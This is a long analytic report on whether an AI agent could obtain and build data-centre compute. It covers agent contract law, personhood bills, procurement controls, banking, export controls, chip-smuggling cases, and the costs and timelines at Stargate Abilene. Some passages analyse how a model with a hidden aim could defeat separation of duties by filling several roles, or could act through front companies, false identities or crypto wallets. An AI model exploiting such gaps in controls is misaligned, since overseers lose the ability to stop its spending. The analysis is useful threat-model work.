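The UNCITRAL Model Law mostly puts the loss on the company. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. Countries can adopt an optional article under which the supplier cannot rely on the order if the company could not reasonably have expected the agent's action and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

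| Agent's order | Could the company have expected it? | Should the supplier have known? | Likely result under the optional article |
|---|---|---|---|
| $230 each | Yes, since agents sometimes overpay | No | The company owes $230 each |
| $23,000 each | Probably not | Yes | The supplier cannot rely on the order |
| $230 each, after the company told the supplier of its $200 limit | Perhaps | Yes | Unclear, so the parties should settle it in their contract |

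Without such an exception, a contract may be binding even at an absurd price. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled against a trading platform that had cancelled cryptocurrency trades made by software at about 250 times the market rate. No human had known about the trades as they happened, so the majority considered whether the programmer had known that the other side was making a mistake, and found no such knowledge. This reasoning is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote the rule that led it to accept a particular price.

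To decide whether a human buyer's order binds a company, US courts ask whether the company's own behaviour gave the supplier good reason to think the buyer had authority. A company that gives someone a purchasing title and access to its ordering system will usually have to honour that person's orders, even those above a spending limit the supplier didn't know about. Courts may well treat an AI buyer's orders the same way, though they have had little chance to rule on the question. The model US act also lets individuals undo certain mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's software, but that rule doesn't help a company whose own software made the mistake.

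Businesses can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in advance on which orders will be binding. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms that companies could use, although the European Law Institute has not yet adopted them.

These rules give companies a strong reason to control their agents, since a company that cannot disown a bad order has to prevent it. They also give suppliers less reason to look into an order that seems normal. If an AI agent misused its authority to buy ordinary servers at ordinary prices, the supplier would probably have a valid contract and could ship the goods without further questions.

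### Legal personality for AI

Legal personality is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies have it, but AI systems do not, and lawmakers in several US states have proposed bills to keep it that way. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) describes one such bill and lists five other states that have passed or considered one: Idaho, Utah, Washington, South Carolina and Missouri. A Kentucky bill would also prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, as James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

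Concern about blame is a large part of the motive. The Oklahoma bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, gave the example of a company that blames its self-driving software for a crash. California has dealt with that problem more directly. Since January 2026, defendants there who developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's harm, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

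In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that legal personality for advanced AI would be unjustified and disastrous. One of their concerns is "machine corporations", and their recommendations include control by natural persons (human beings).

Denying AI legal personhood probably protects people less than it appears to, because a company is already a legal person. If a company's human directors approved whatever their AI proposed, the AI could use the company to sign contracts, hold property and borrow money. Every document would have a human's name on it, and it isn't clear that any of the personhood bills would apply. The directors could still stop the AI at any time, which protects people as long as the directors are paying attention.

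### Internal controls on company spending

Large companies do not rely on the honesty of one buyer. Suppose the company above orders its 3,500 power supplies at $195 each, for $682,500. Four common controls apply to the order:

- **Approval limits.** A buyer might be able to commit $10,000 and a manager $250,000, so this order would go to the finance director.
- **Separation of duties.** The buyer who places the order cannot add a new supplier to the payment system or release the money.
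- **Three-way matching.** Accounts staff compare the purchase order, the delivery record and the invoice before they pay.
- **Audit.** Someone outside the purchasing department later examines a sample of transactions and looks for patterns.

If the supplier delivers 3,300 power supplies and bills for 3,500, the match will show an overcharge of 200 × $195 = $39,000. But it won't show whether anyone needed them, and each of the other controls has a similar gap.

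| Control | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval limit | A single commitment that is too large | Many small orders, unless there is also a monthly limit |
| Separation of duties | One person inventing a supplier and paying it | Several people working together |
| Three-way matching | Short deliveries, wrong prices, invoices with no order | A genuine order for something the company should not have bought |
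| Audit | Odd patterns and missing records | Losses it finds too late to recover |

An agent that misused a real budget to buy real hardware would pass the three-way match, since the order, delivery and invoice would all agree. The control most likely to stop it is an approver who asks what the hardware is for and knows the company's plans well enough to recognise a bad answer.

Companies that use AI agents can build some of these limits into software. *Redesigning Supply Chains for Autonomous AI Agents* (Zhang, 2026) recommends encoding spending limits, lists of approved suppliers, rules on substituting products and conditions for calling in a human, and keeping enough records to reconstruct why an agent placed an order. In Zhang's hypothetical example, an agent buys during a price spike and the invoices come in 12% above the expected range. Invoice-matching software would flag the difference,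 but the company and supplier could still argue over whether the agent had authority to pay that much. Speed adds to the problem, because orders that used to take days of human review can go out in seconds.

These are recommendations from a practitioner, and companies may follow them unevenly. A hard limit in the payment system is still much safer than an instruction to the agent, because the agent cannot misread the limit or reason its way around it.

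Separation of duties weakens most when AI agents fill several roles. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of employees would help to steal from the company. If the buyer, the approver and the payment clerk are independent, then:

chance that all three are willing = 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one in a million

Suppose instead that copies of one AI model fill all three roles, and that there is a 1% chance the model has a hidden aim that would lead it to divert money. Because the copies share their training, the chance that all three have this aim is still about 1%, which is 10,000 times higher than if three people each had an independent 1% chance of being dishonest. Human thieves also have to find and recruit one another, and each approach risks exposure, while the three copies might cooperate without exchanging a message.

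Giving one model three job titles does not create three independent checks, though the example somewhat exaggerates the difference between copies of a model and human colleagues. Human colleagues are not fully independent, since a manager can pressure a clerk, and copies of one model can behave differently when they have different instructions and see different information.

Three-way matching has a similar weakness. It works because a buyer writes the order, a person on the loading dock records the delivery and a supplier sends the invoice. If one AI system writes the order and keeps the delivery record, an accountant may be comparing two entries from the same source.

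A company can restore some independence without going back to manual purchasing. It can use models from different developers, although those may share some weaknesses. It can leave the matching to ordinary software, since comparing three numbers takes no judgement. It can also keep a person in charge of adding suppliers and releasing large payments.

### Banks, credit and payment systems for AI agents

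A US bank that opens an account for a person must collect their name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify their identity. When a company first opens an account, the bank generally also has to identify anyone who owns 25% or more of the company and one person who controls it. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to a federal register, which makes the bank's check more important.

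An AI with no lawful principal cannot truthfully complete these forms, so it would need a human customer or a false identity. The bank checks that the named people exist and are who they claim to be, but it has much less insight into who, or what, makes the company's decisions. Banks also monitor accounts for suspicious payments, though a technology company buying servers would look fairly ordinary.

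Suppliers check whether a customer can pay by looking at credit reports, accounts and references from other suppliers, and then decide how much to deliver before payment. A customer with a good record may get 30 days to pay after delivery, while a new one may have to pay a deposit or the full price in advance. If the supplier of the power supplies wanted full payment with the order and took 12 weeks to deliver, the new customer would have $682,500 tied up until delivery. Credit checks therefore slow down a new buyer with little money, but a buyer with plenty of cash can avoid most of them by paying early.

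Payment companies have started to build systems for AI agents. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced services that give an agent a substitute card number, which the cardholder can restrict or cancel. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced that September, adds signed records called mandates. One mandate records what the user wants the agent to buy, and another records the exact goods and price. In a dispute, the merchant and the bank can use the mandates to check whether the purchase matched the user's instructions.

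These systems are designed for delegated authority. They connect each agent to an account holder whose identity a bank has already checked, and make it easy to set a spending cap. They can show that the user authorised a purchase of graphics cards, but not why the agent suggested it. They are mainly for online shopping, whereas companies usually pay for industrial equipment by bank transfer.

Cryptocurrency partly removes the need for a bank. Software can control a cryptocurrency wallet with only a secret key, and Coinbase's x402 system, launched in May 2025, lets programs pay for online services in stablecoins, which are digital tokens usually tied to the dollar. An independent AI could therefore hold money and buy some services without opening an account in anyone's name. Large hardware purchases would be harder, because few suppliers of electrical transformers want payment in tokens, and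 US exchanges that turn tokens into dollars have to identify their customers.

### Export controls on advanced chips

Governments check buyers of AI chips more closely than buyers of most other hardware. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this, mainly to keep the most powerful chips from reaching China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

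BIS eased one part of the controls in early 2026 and tightened others later in the year. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to send certain chips to China. The conditions include a cap on each product's shipments to China and Macau, set at 50% of its shipments to customers in the United States, and a requirement that the Chinese buyer screen remote users of the chips.

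In May, BIS confirmed that licence requirements for companies headquartered in China, Macau or an embargoed country also cover their subsidiaries elsewhere, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. Then, on November 19, BIS published a rule on remote access, meaning the use of chips in someone else's data centre.

Before November, exporters needed licences for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The table shows how the main rules apply to some typical buyers, based on the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and Legal 500.

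| Buyer and use | Does the seller need an export licence? |
|---|---|
| US company, for its own use in the United States | No, because nothing leaves the country |
| US company, for its own use in Malaysia | Not under the new country rule, if the exporter files monthly reports |
| Malaysian company, for use in Malaysia | Yes |
| Foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes, in any country |
| Foreign data centre that rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies | Yes, in any country |

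A "large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, so an order for 4,800 of them would be more than six times the threshold. Splitting the chips among connected data centres makes no difference, because their computing power is added together.

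The rule makes sellers learn about their customers' customers. If a foreign data centre cannot or will not give enough information about its customers, the rule treats the exporter as knowing about a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule's legal basis is open to question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to its export rules, and had supported a bill that would have given it more authority.

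All of these tests depend on where the chips go, who owns the customer and how much computing power is involved, not on whether a person or an AI chose to buy the chips. An AI agent at a US company would not need an export licence to order chips for a US data centre. Export controls are a much greater obstacle to a new foreign company, which an AI without a lawful principal might have to use as a front.

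### How well the checks have worked

Criminal cases over chip exports are the best public evidence of how well these checks work against buyers who lie. The buyers were human, and many of the cases are still before the courts.

In one of these cases, two companies that stood to profit from a sale kept checking the buyers, even though the buyers had money and signed certificates. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, three men used the name of a Thai company in October 2023 to order 750 servers for about $170 million, intending to send the chips to China. They had paid more than $20 million when a compliance review led the seller to question a link to China. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the final user in Thailand, and the sale collapsed. Another order in April 2024, for 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company, also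 failed.

The checks failed in a much larger case. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. Prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the manufacturer and a manager in its Taiwan office helped the buyer deceive the manufacturer's compliance team. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that one of the three defendants, an outside contractor, has pleaded guilty to four counts. NDTV Profit reports that the co-founder pleaded not guilty.

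| Case | Amount | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Orders in the names of Thai companies | $170 million for the first order | The seller and the chipmaker did not complete the sale |
| Southeast Asian company | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted | The servers reached China; prosecutors brought charges in March 2026 |
| Earthmade Computer, California | More than $300 million | The servers reached China; police arrested the owner in October 2026 |
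| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million exported or attempted | Some chips got out; the company and its owner pleaded guilty |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 450 chips | 400 got out; agents stopped the other 50 |

The figures for Earthmade come from the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), and those for Hao Global from EIN Presswire's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. The Florida figures come from Dennis's *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (2026), which puts the total for the last four cases in the table at roughly $974 million. That total is only a rough guide because it adds the value of servers in some cases to payments received in another.

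These cases show that false buyers have obtained hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of restricted hardware, several times the value of the $144 million chip order, and that checks can work before delivery when the seller and chipmaker both investigate. They can't be used to calculate a success rate because they include only schemes that investigators discovered. The inside help in the $2.5 billion case is especially relevant to companies that automate compliance. If an AI system both prepared sales and approved the buyers, a single flaw or hidden aim in it could have the same effect as a corrupt insider.

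Investigators often act only after the goods have shipped. In the $2.5 billion case, about ten months passed between the shipments in spring 2025 and the charges. Prosecution does not recover the chips, so it protects mainly by deterring the next buyer. The most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison, although *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports a sentence of only a year and a day in another case. The threat of prison does not deter an AI system, but it may deter the people an AI would need to sign papers, open accounts or receive deliveries.

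## Building a data centre: how much of the work is buying and coordinating

A company with money, legal standing and the right licences still has to turn them into working hardware. One of the best-documented recent attempts is the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where the developer Crusoe is putting up eight data-centre buildings with a total power capacity of 1.2 gigawatts (GW). Each building is meant to hold about 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), so the campus would hold about 400,000. The order for 4,800 chips in the earlier examples would fill about a tenth of one building.

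Construction began in June 2024, and Crusoe (2025) expected to finish the whole campus by mid-2026. The first two buildings were running by September 2025, a record pace among the projects covered in Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Crusoe had planned to finish the next two in March 2026, but Cleanview reports that they were still not online in June, although Epoch AI had estimated in April that four buildings were working. By March, Crusoe (2026) had moved the completion date for all eight buildings to the end of the year.

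### What the campus costs

Epoch AI (2025) puts the typical cost of an AI data centre at $29 billion per gigawatt of total power. For Abilene, that gives:

total cost = 1.2 × $29 billion = about $35 billion

Computing hardware accounts for about 68% of the cost, based on the split in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. For Abilene, that would be $24 billion, leaving $11 billion for land, buildings, electrical and cooling equipment, and construction labour.

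The $11 billion is probably too low for this site. Converge Digest's *1.2GW AI Campus in Abilene Moves to Phase Two* (2025) describes a $15 billion joint venture to build the campus. Cleanview quotes Crusoe's chief executive as saying that the company's data centres cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including their gas plants. At that rate, Abilene would cost $23 billion without chips. A more usual figure for an empty building with power is $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt. The total for Abilene is therefore between $35 billion and $47 billion, and the calculations below use $40 billion. Memory has become more expensive since Epoch AI made its estimate, so the same hardware might cost more today.

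### From an empty site to working servers

The table lists the main steps for a campus of this size. Many of them run at the same time.

| Step | Cost | Typical wait | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and tenant | Part of the building cost | Months | Developer, landowner, future tenant |
| Permits | Fees and staff time | Days to years | Developer's engineers and lawyers, regulators |
| Grid connection | Depends on the lines needed | 4 years on average | Utility |
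| On-site gas power | $2,000–$3,000 per kilowatt | 18–36 months for small turbines, over 5 years for some large ones | Turbine maker, power contractor |
| Large transformers | Part of the electrical systems, which are 40–50% of the building cost | 128–144 weeks | Specialised factories |
| Construction | $11–23 billion for everything except computing hardware | 18–24 months for the shell | Thousands of tradespeople |
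| Chips and memory | About $24 billion | A year or more without a reservation | Chip and memory makers |
| Cooling | Part of the building cost | Installed during construction | Mechanical contractor |
| Installation and testing | Part of the building cost | About 5 months after the roof is on | Electricians, network engineers |

Developers choose sites mainly for power, natural gas and light regulation. Distance from users matters little, because an AI model takes far longer to process a request than the request takes to travel, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A project with a good site can still fail for lack of a tenant. Crusoe paused a planned data centre in Wyoming after it failed to win customers including Google, according to Collins's *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan* (2026). Local politics can also stop a project. Lordstown, Ohio, which has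 a Stargate site, has banned future data centres.

Permit outcomes vary the most. Cleanview reports that Texas approved Crusoe's application for a 360-megawatt gas plant in six days. In New Jersey, a developer building for Microsoft has repeatedly failed to get an air permit for its power plant, and may need a fuller permit that would take years. New Mexico's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline to a third Stargate site. These applications may have required similar paperwork, but only the Texas regulator gave a quick approval.

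Grid power is usually the longest wait. Developers wait an average of four years from their first request to the day the utility can deliver power, according to figures from the property firm JLL reported in Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*. In 2022 the wait was 12 to 18 months. Crusoe avoided part of it by building its own gas plant. WTOP's *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026) reports that the plant has a capacity of 350 megawatts and that Oracle, which runs the computing hardware, has described it as a backup, since the campus draws mainly on the grid.

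Turbine waits and prices come from The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. At $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt, 350 megawatts of gas power would cost $0.7 billion to $1.05 billion. Both grid and on-site power need transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. The transformer waits in the table are averages from a 2025 survey cited in National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*. The electrical systems' share of the building cost is an estimate from Giga Energy's *How much does it cost to build an AI data center*. Giga Energy sells to data-centre builders, so it is not a neutral source.

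Construction takes the most people. In late 2025, Crusoe said 7,000 tradespeople were coming to the Abilene site every day, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*. Oracle started delivering racks of chips in June 2025, according to Converge Digest's *Crusoe Energizes Abilene Data Center Online with Oracle and NVIDIA GB200 Racks*, a year after construction began. If the racks had come much earlier, there would have been no power for them.

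The following winter, cold weather disrupted the liquid cooling and took several finished buildings offline for days, as Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* describes. The five months for installation and testing are Epoch AI's assumption for estimating opening dates from satellite images, and they cover fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network.

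### Share of the working hours

Official staffing data give a rough estimate of the share of working hours spent on buying and coordinating. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction of Buildings* gives 2025 employment counts for several of the relevant occupations. For the total workforce, AGC (2026), from a trade association for contractors, lists 1,859,000 employees in May 2025, with 933,000 in residential building and 926,000 in nonresidential building.

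| Who counts as a buyer or coordinator | Employees | Share of workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Cost estimators only | 35,060 | 1.9% |
| Cost estimators and construction managers | 184,100 | 9.9% |
| The same plus first-line supervisors | 362,360 | 19.5% |

If everyone works similar hours, these are also shares of hours worked. The middle row is the most natural definition, but it includes some work that isn't buying or coordinating and leaves out some that is. Construction managers also check safety and quality on site. Supervisors spend part of the day coordinating crews by telling them what to do next, and part of it showing them how to do the work.

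The table omits purchasing agents, but including them would hardly change it. In the late 2000s, nonresidential building employed 2,260 of them, about 0.3% of its roughly 800,000 workers, according to federal figures (New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions' *Nonresidential Building Construction*). Builders evidently leave most of their buying to managers, estimators and the firms they hire.

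The table also covers only general building firms, and much of a data centre is the work of electrical and mechanical contractors. They have proportionally fewer managers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 609,100 construction managers in the country, of whom 17%, or about 104,000, work for specialty trade contractors. Subtracting the other branches in AGC's table leaves about 5.2 million employees in those trades:

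104,000 ÷ 5,200,000 = 2%

Nonresidential building firms employ 15% of the 609,100 managers, who by the same calculation make up about 10% of those firms' 926,000 employees. A data centre needs both kinds of firm, so 5% to 10% of hours on site seems a reasonable central guess, within an outer range of 2% to 20%.

These figures leave out the thousands of people who make the chips, turbines and steel. If their hours were counted, the hours of buyers who work in the same factories would count too, so the share of work that is buying and coordinating could rise or fall.

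### Share of the money

No public accounts show what Crusoe and its partners spend on buying and coordination, so the estimate has to come from headcounts and wages. Suppose an average of 5,000 people work on the site for the two and a half years from June 2024 to the end of 2026. That is fewer than the 7,000 who worked there in late 2025, because the site was quieter at the start.

5,000 people × 2.5 years = 12,500 worker-years

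Construction managers earn $122,870 a year on average, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. We assume each coordinator costs $200,000 a year, including benefits, software and office space. The high case doubles the headcount to include buyers, lawyers and planners who work elsewhere for Crusoe, Oracle, OpenAI and the utility.

| Case | Coordinators' share of hours | Worker-years | Cost | Share of $40 billion |
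|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 250 | $50 million | 0.1% |
| Middle | 10% | 1,250 | $250 million | 0.6% |
| High | 20%, plus as many people off site | 5,000 | $1 billion | 2.5% |

So the work of buying and coordinating probably takes less than 3% of the budget. But the people who do it decide how to spend nearly all the rest, because almost every dollar goes to other companies for chips, equipment or labour. This supports premise 2 of the takeover argument, which holds that a physical buildout consists largely of things for sale. It gives less support to the idea that buying those things is most of the work, because the price of a chip includes the work of designing and making it, which the buyer doesn't do.

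### Share of the time

A project's critical path is its longest chain of dependent steps, which sets the earliest date the project can finish. Coordination shortens the project only if it is on this path or changes what is on it.

Abilene gives an upper estimate. The contractors' team formed about five months before work started in late July 2024, according to Bernstein (2026), in *Crusoe Energy’s West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration*. The first two buildings were running about 14 months later. If the whole five months had gone on contracts and planning, coordination would have taken:

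5 ÷ 19 = 26% of the time

Much of that time went on intensive design, which is engineering. However, some coordination after July 2024 may also have delayed the builders. Crusoe had also probably started looking for a site and customers before the team formed.

The table shows a different case, an invented 54-month project that waits the average four years for grid power. The three middle rows add up to those 48 months, but the split between working time and queuing time in each row is an assumption, meant only to illustrate how the two differ.

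| Stage on the critical path | Total months | Buying and coordinating | Other work | Waiting in a queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site deal and application to the utility | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Utility studies and approvals | 18 | 1 | 3 | 14 |
| Remaining wait for transformers and other equipment | 18 | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| Power lines and substation | 12 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Final connection and testing | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
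| **Total** | **54** | **5** | **18** | **31** |

Here coordination takes 5 of 54 months, or 9%, and queuing takes 57%. A transformer may have a lead time of two and a half years, but for most of that time the order waits behind other orders. If coordination took half the time assumed in the table, its share would fall to about 5%. Coordination therefore plausibly takes 5% to 25% of the time on large projects, with the highest shares on projects with the shortest queues.

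The three measures give very different results:

| Measure | Rough range | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours on site | 2–20% | Work in factories and in offices elsewhere |
| Money spent on the functions | 0.1–2.5% | The value of good decisions |
| Time on the critical path | 5–25% | Coordination that happens alongside slower steps |

They disagree mostly because a buyer's mistakes cost far more than the buyer's salary. Suppose Oracle's $24 billion of hardware loses its value evenly over five years. If all of it has arrived and one late transformer keeps it switched off, the delay costs:

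$24 billion ÷ 60 months = $400 million a month

One month of that would pay for all the coordination in the middle case above. Coordination's share of the work, measured by money, is also low because chips are so expensive. If the same building held cheap servers, the same amount of coordination would take a larger share of the budget.

### How much time faster coordination would save

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that coordination takes 20% of the critical path and AI does it ten times faster. The other 80% takes as long as before, and the 20% shrinks to 2%:

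new duration = 80% + 20% ÷ 10 = 82%

The project is 18% shorter. More generally, if coordination takes a share s of the path and AI speeds it up k times:

time saved = s × (1 − 1/k)

| Coordination's share of the path | Saved at 10 times the speed | Saved if coordination took no time | Months saved from 54, at 10 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 5% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 9% | 10% | 4.9 |
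| 20% | 18% | 20% | 9.7 |
| 40% | 36% | 40% | 19.4 |

Making buying and coordinating infinitely fast, rather than ten times faster, would save very little extra time. The share of the schedule they take up matters far more, and that share is small for a project waiting in a queue for power.

The bottom row also overstates the benefit slightly. The building needs about 33 months: four for site work, 24 for the shell and five for installation. Getting power sooner than that saves no time, because the building is then the critical path.

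The tenfold speed-up is also optimistic for work that involves a counterparty. An AI agent can answer a utility's question in seconds, but the utility may take six weeks to ask the next one. AI agents on both sides would help, but a regulator's public comment period would last as long as before.

However, the formula leaves out the most valuable thing a good buyer does, which is to order at the right time. Suppose a building's shell takes 24 months to build and its transformer has a lead time of 128 weeks, or 29.5 months. If the buyer orders the transformer on the day construction starts, it arrives five and a half months after the shell is ready. Ordering six months earlier brings it in two weeks before the shell is ready. This doesn't require the buyer to do more work or work faster, but it does require committing money to a project that hasn't started.

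Crusoe seems to have been good at having equipment ready when workers needed it. Justin Tinoco, president of the electrical contractor Rosendin, told Bernstein that electrical equipment was waiting on site for the electricians to install. Rosendin also assembled 60% of the electrical infrastructure in a factory, which cut the labour needed on site. Tinoco was praising a client, and the campus he described later fell behind schedule. Still, keeping thousands of electricians busy matters a lot when the whole project depends on them.

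Many developers are less careful. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and data-centre industries, finds that some companies announce enormous campuses before they have ordered the equipment with the longest lead times. It also finds that more than four years can pass between buying land and delivering a data centre. An AI that only made sure companies ordered this equipment on time could save some of them more time than an AI that negotiated ten times faster.

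### Shortages that a better buyer can get around

In 2026, a good buyer of data-centre equipment puts more effort into getting equipment at all than into finding the lowest price. When equipment is short, they can look for a substitute, reserve supply early or pay more than other buyers.

Cleanview reports that the large turbines power plants normally use had lead times of up to seven years, so for its power plant Crusoe chose smaller ones derived from jet engines. It ordered ten in December 2024 and 19 more in June 2025. Other Stargate developers ordered more than 670 piston engines for one site and planned 2.45 GW of fuel cells for another. Nobody had tested these designs on anything like this scale, and lead times for the substitutes soon grew as well.

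Grid power, the conventional choice, worked better for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's rivals. Amazon started building a grid-powered campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at around the same time as the Abilene project. By Cleanview's measurements, it passed 1 GW in March 2026, ahead of Abilene. A substitute for grid power that gets the first building running sooner does not necessarily finish the whole campus sooner.

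Data centres that generate their own power still have to wait for equipment. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* found that temporary on-site power needs many of the same scarce components as grid power. In its scenarios, disruptions to the supply of generating equipment would cut available capacity by 7% to 31% by 2030, compared with a case with no extra delays.

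Chips are harder to substitute. An AI chip needs packaging, a process that joins the processor to its memory. 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*, a Taiwanese news report, estimates that TSMC in Taiwan will package 85.8% of the high-end AI chips that cloud companies use in 2027. Intel offers an alternative, which Amazon expects to use for some chips in the first half of 2027 and Google for a new one in the first half of 2028. Switching requires engineers to design the chip for Intel's method. Data centres can't use chips that haven't been packaged, so a packaging shortage can delay deliveries even when the chips themselves are available, as Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* points out.

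Buyers now commonly reserve almost everything on the list early. Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026). The transformer maker HD Hyundai Electric has a backlog of more than three years of orders and is discussing deliveries up to 2030 with some customers (Jim, in *Il n'y a pas que Nvidia*).

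Memory makers have gone furthest, signing three- to five-year agreements with AI and cloud companies that cover up to 70% of their capacity (Han's *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (2026)). By October, Samsung had allocated all its 2027 output of HBM4, the newest type of the fast stacked memory that AI chips need (CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026)).

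The allocation process rewards buyers with good information. *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”*, a Chinese report by 鲍, describes how buyers paid deposits in July and August 2026 to secure memory for the following year. Some companies did not know these months were important, and those that knew kept quiet to avoid having to share. Even buyers who took part typically got only 60% to 70% of what they wanted.

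An AI agent that followed industry news and contacted every supplier weekly would be unlikely to miss such a period. It could also learn to exaggerate how much it needs. A buyer who needs 100 units and expects to get 65% of any request has a reason to ask for 154. Inflated requests contribute to the bullwhip effect. Deposits discourage them, because the buyer also has to pay a deposit on the units it doesn't need.

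The last option is to pay more. TSMC may charge up to 25% extra to customers who want more than their original allocation, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Utilities have to outbid well-funded data-centre developers for transformers, the Johns Hopkins researcher Yury Dvorkin says in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026). Developers are willing to pay more because a delay can cost them more than the higher price. For example, if paying double for $100 million of transformers gets them a month earlier, the developer spends an extra $100 million to avoid a delay that could cost $400 million.

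TSMC acts the same way when it is the buyer. It normally uses its size to get discounts or extra features from its equipment makers, but this year it has reportedly paid the existing prices to get its machines on time. If one of the industry's most powerful buyers has stopped haggling, the negotiating skill described earlier matters less for this kind of purchase than having money and starting early.

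### Shortages that no buyer can get around

All three methods help one buyer more than they help buyers as a group. If a developer outbids a utility for a transformer, the developer's project speeds up, the utility's slows down, and the number of transformers stays the same. Supply grows only when factories expand, which also takes time.

| Item | Recent supply | Planned increase |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines from GE Vernova | 20 GW a year | 24 GW a year in 2028, 30 GW by 2030 |
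| Advanced chip packaging at TSMC | About 106,000 wafers a month | 227,000 a month in 2027 |
| TSMC's most advanced chips | Short in 2026 | New factories start production between early 2027 and mid-2028 |
| Memory from SK Hynix | Below demand until 2030, by its own forecast | One new $13 billion plant opens only in 2030 |

The first two turbine figures are from GE Vernova (2026) and the third from MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. The packaging figures are from Tom's Hardware. The factory dates are from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026), except SK Hynix's, which are from Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*.

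GE Vernova's order book gives a sense of the queue. It reached 116 GW in July 2026, when the company was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). At 20 GW a year:

116 ÷ 20 = 5.8 years of production

If output rises as planned, the company will clear these orders somewhat sooner. But new orders keep coming, and it expects that by the end of 2027 it will have sold everything it can make through 2032.

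Transformers are similarly hard to get. Trapnell reports that lead times have grown from about six months to more than two years over roughly four years, and that the Johns Hopkins team expects a US shortfall of nearly 15% by 2030 if demand is high. Only one American company makes the special steel for transformer cores, according to National Law Review.

Physics also limits the supply of memory. A factory makes fewer chips of the newer types because they are larger and have more layers, as a Samsung executive explained when discussing the company's third-quarter results. CNews also cites an estimate that demand for stacked memory is about twice the supply.

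AI could help the factories too. A new chip factory is also a large project with its own suppliers, permits and late deliveries, and the makers of its machines have their own suppliers. But if a toolmaker, a chip factory and a data centre each finish 18% sooner, and each has to wait for the one before, the whole chain also finishes 18% sooner, not more.

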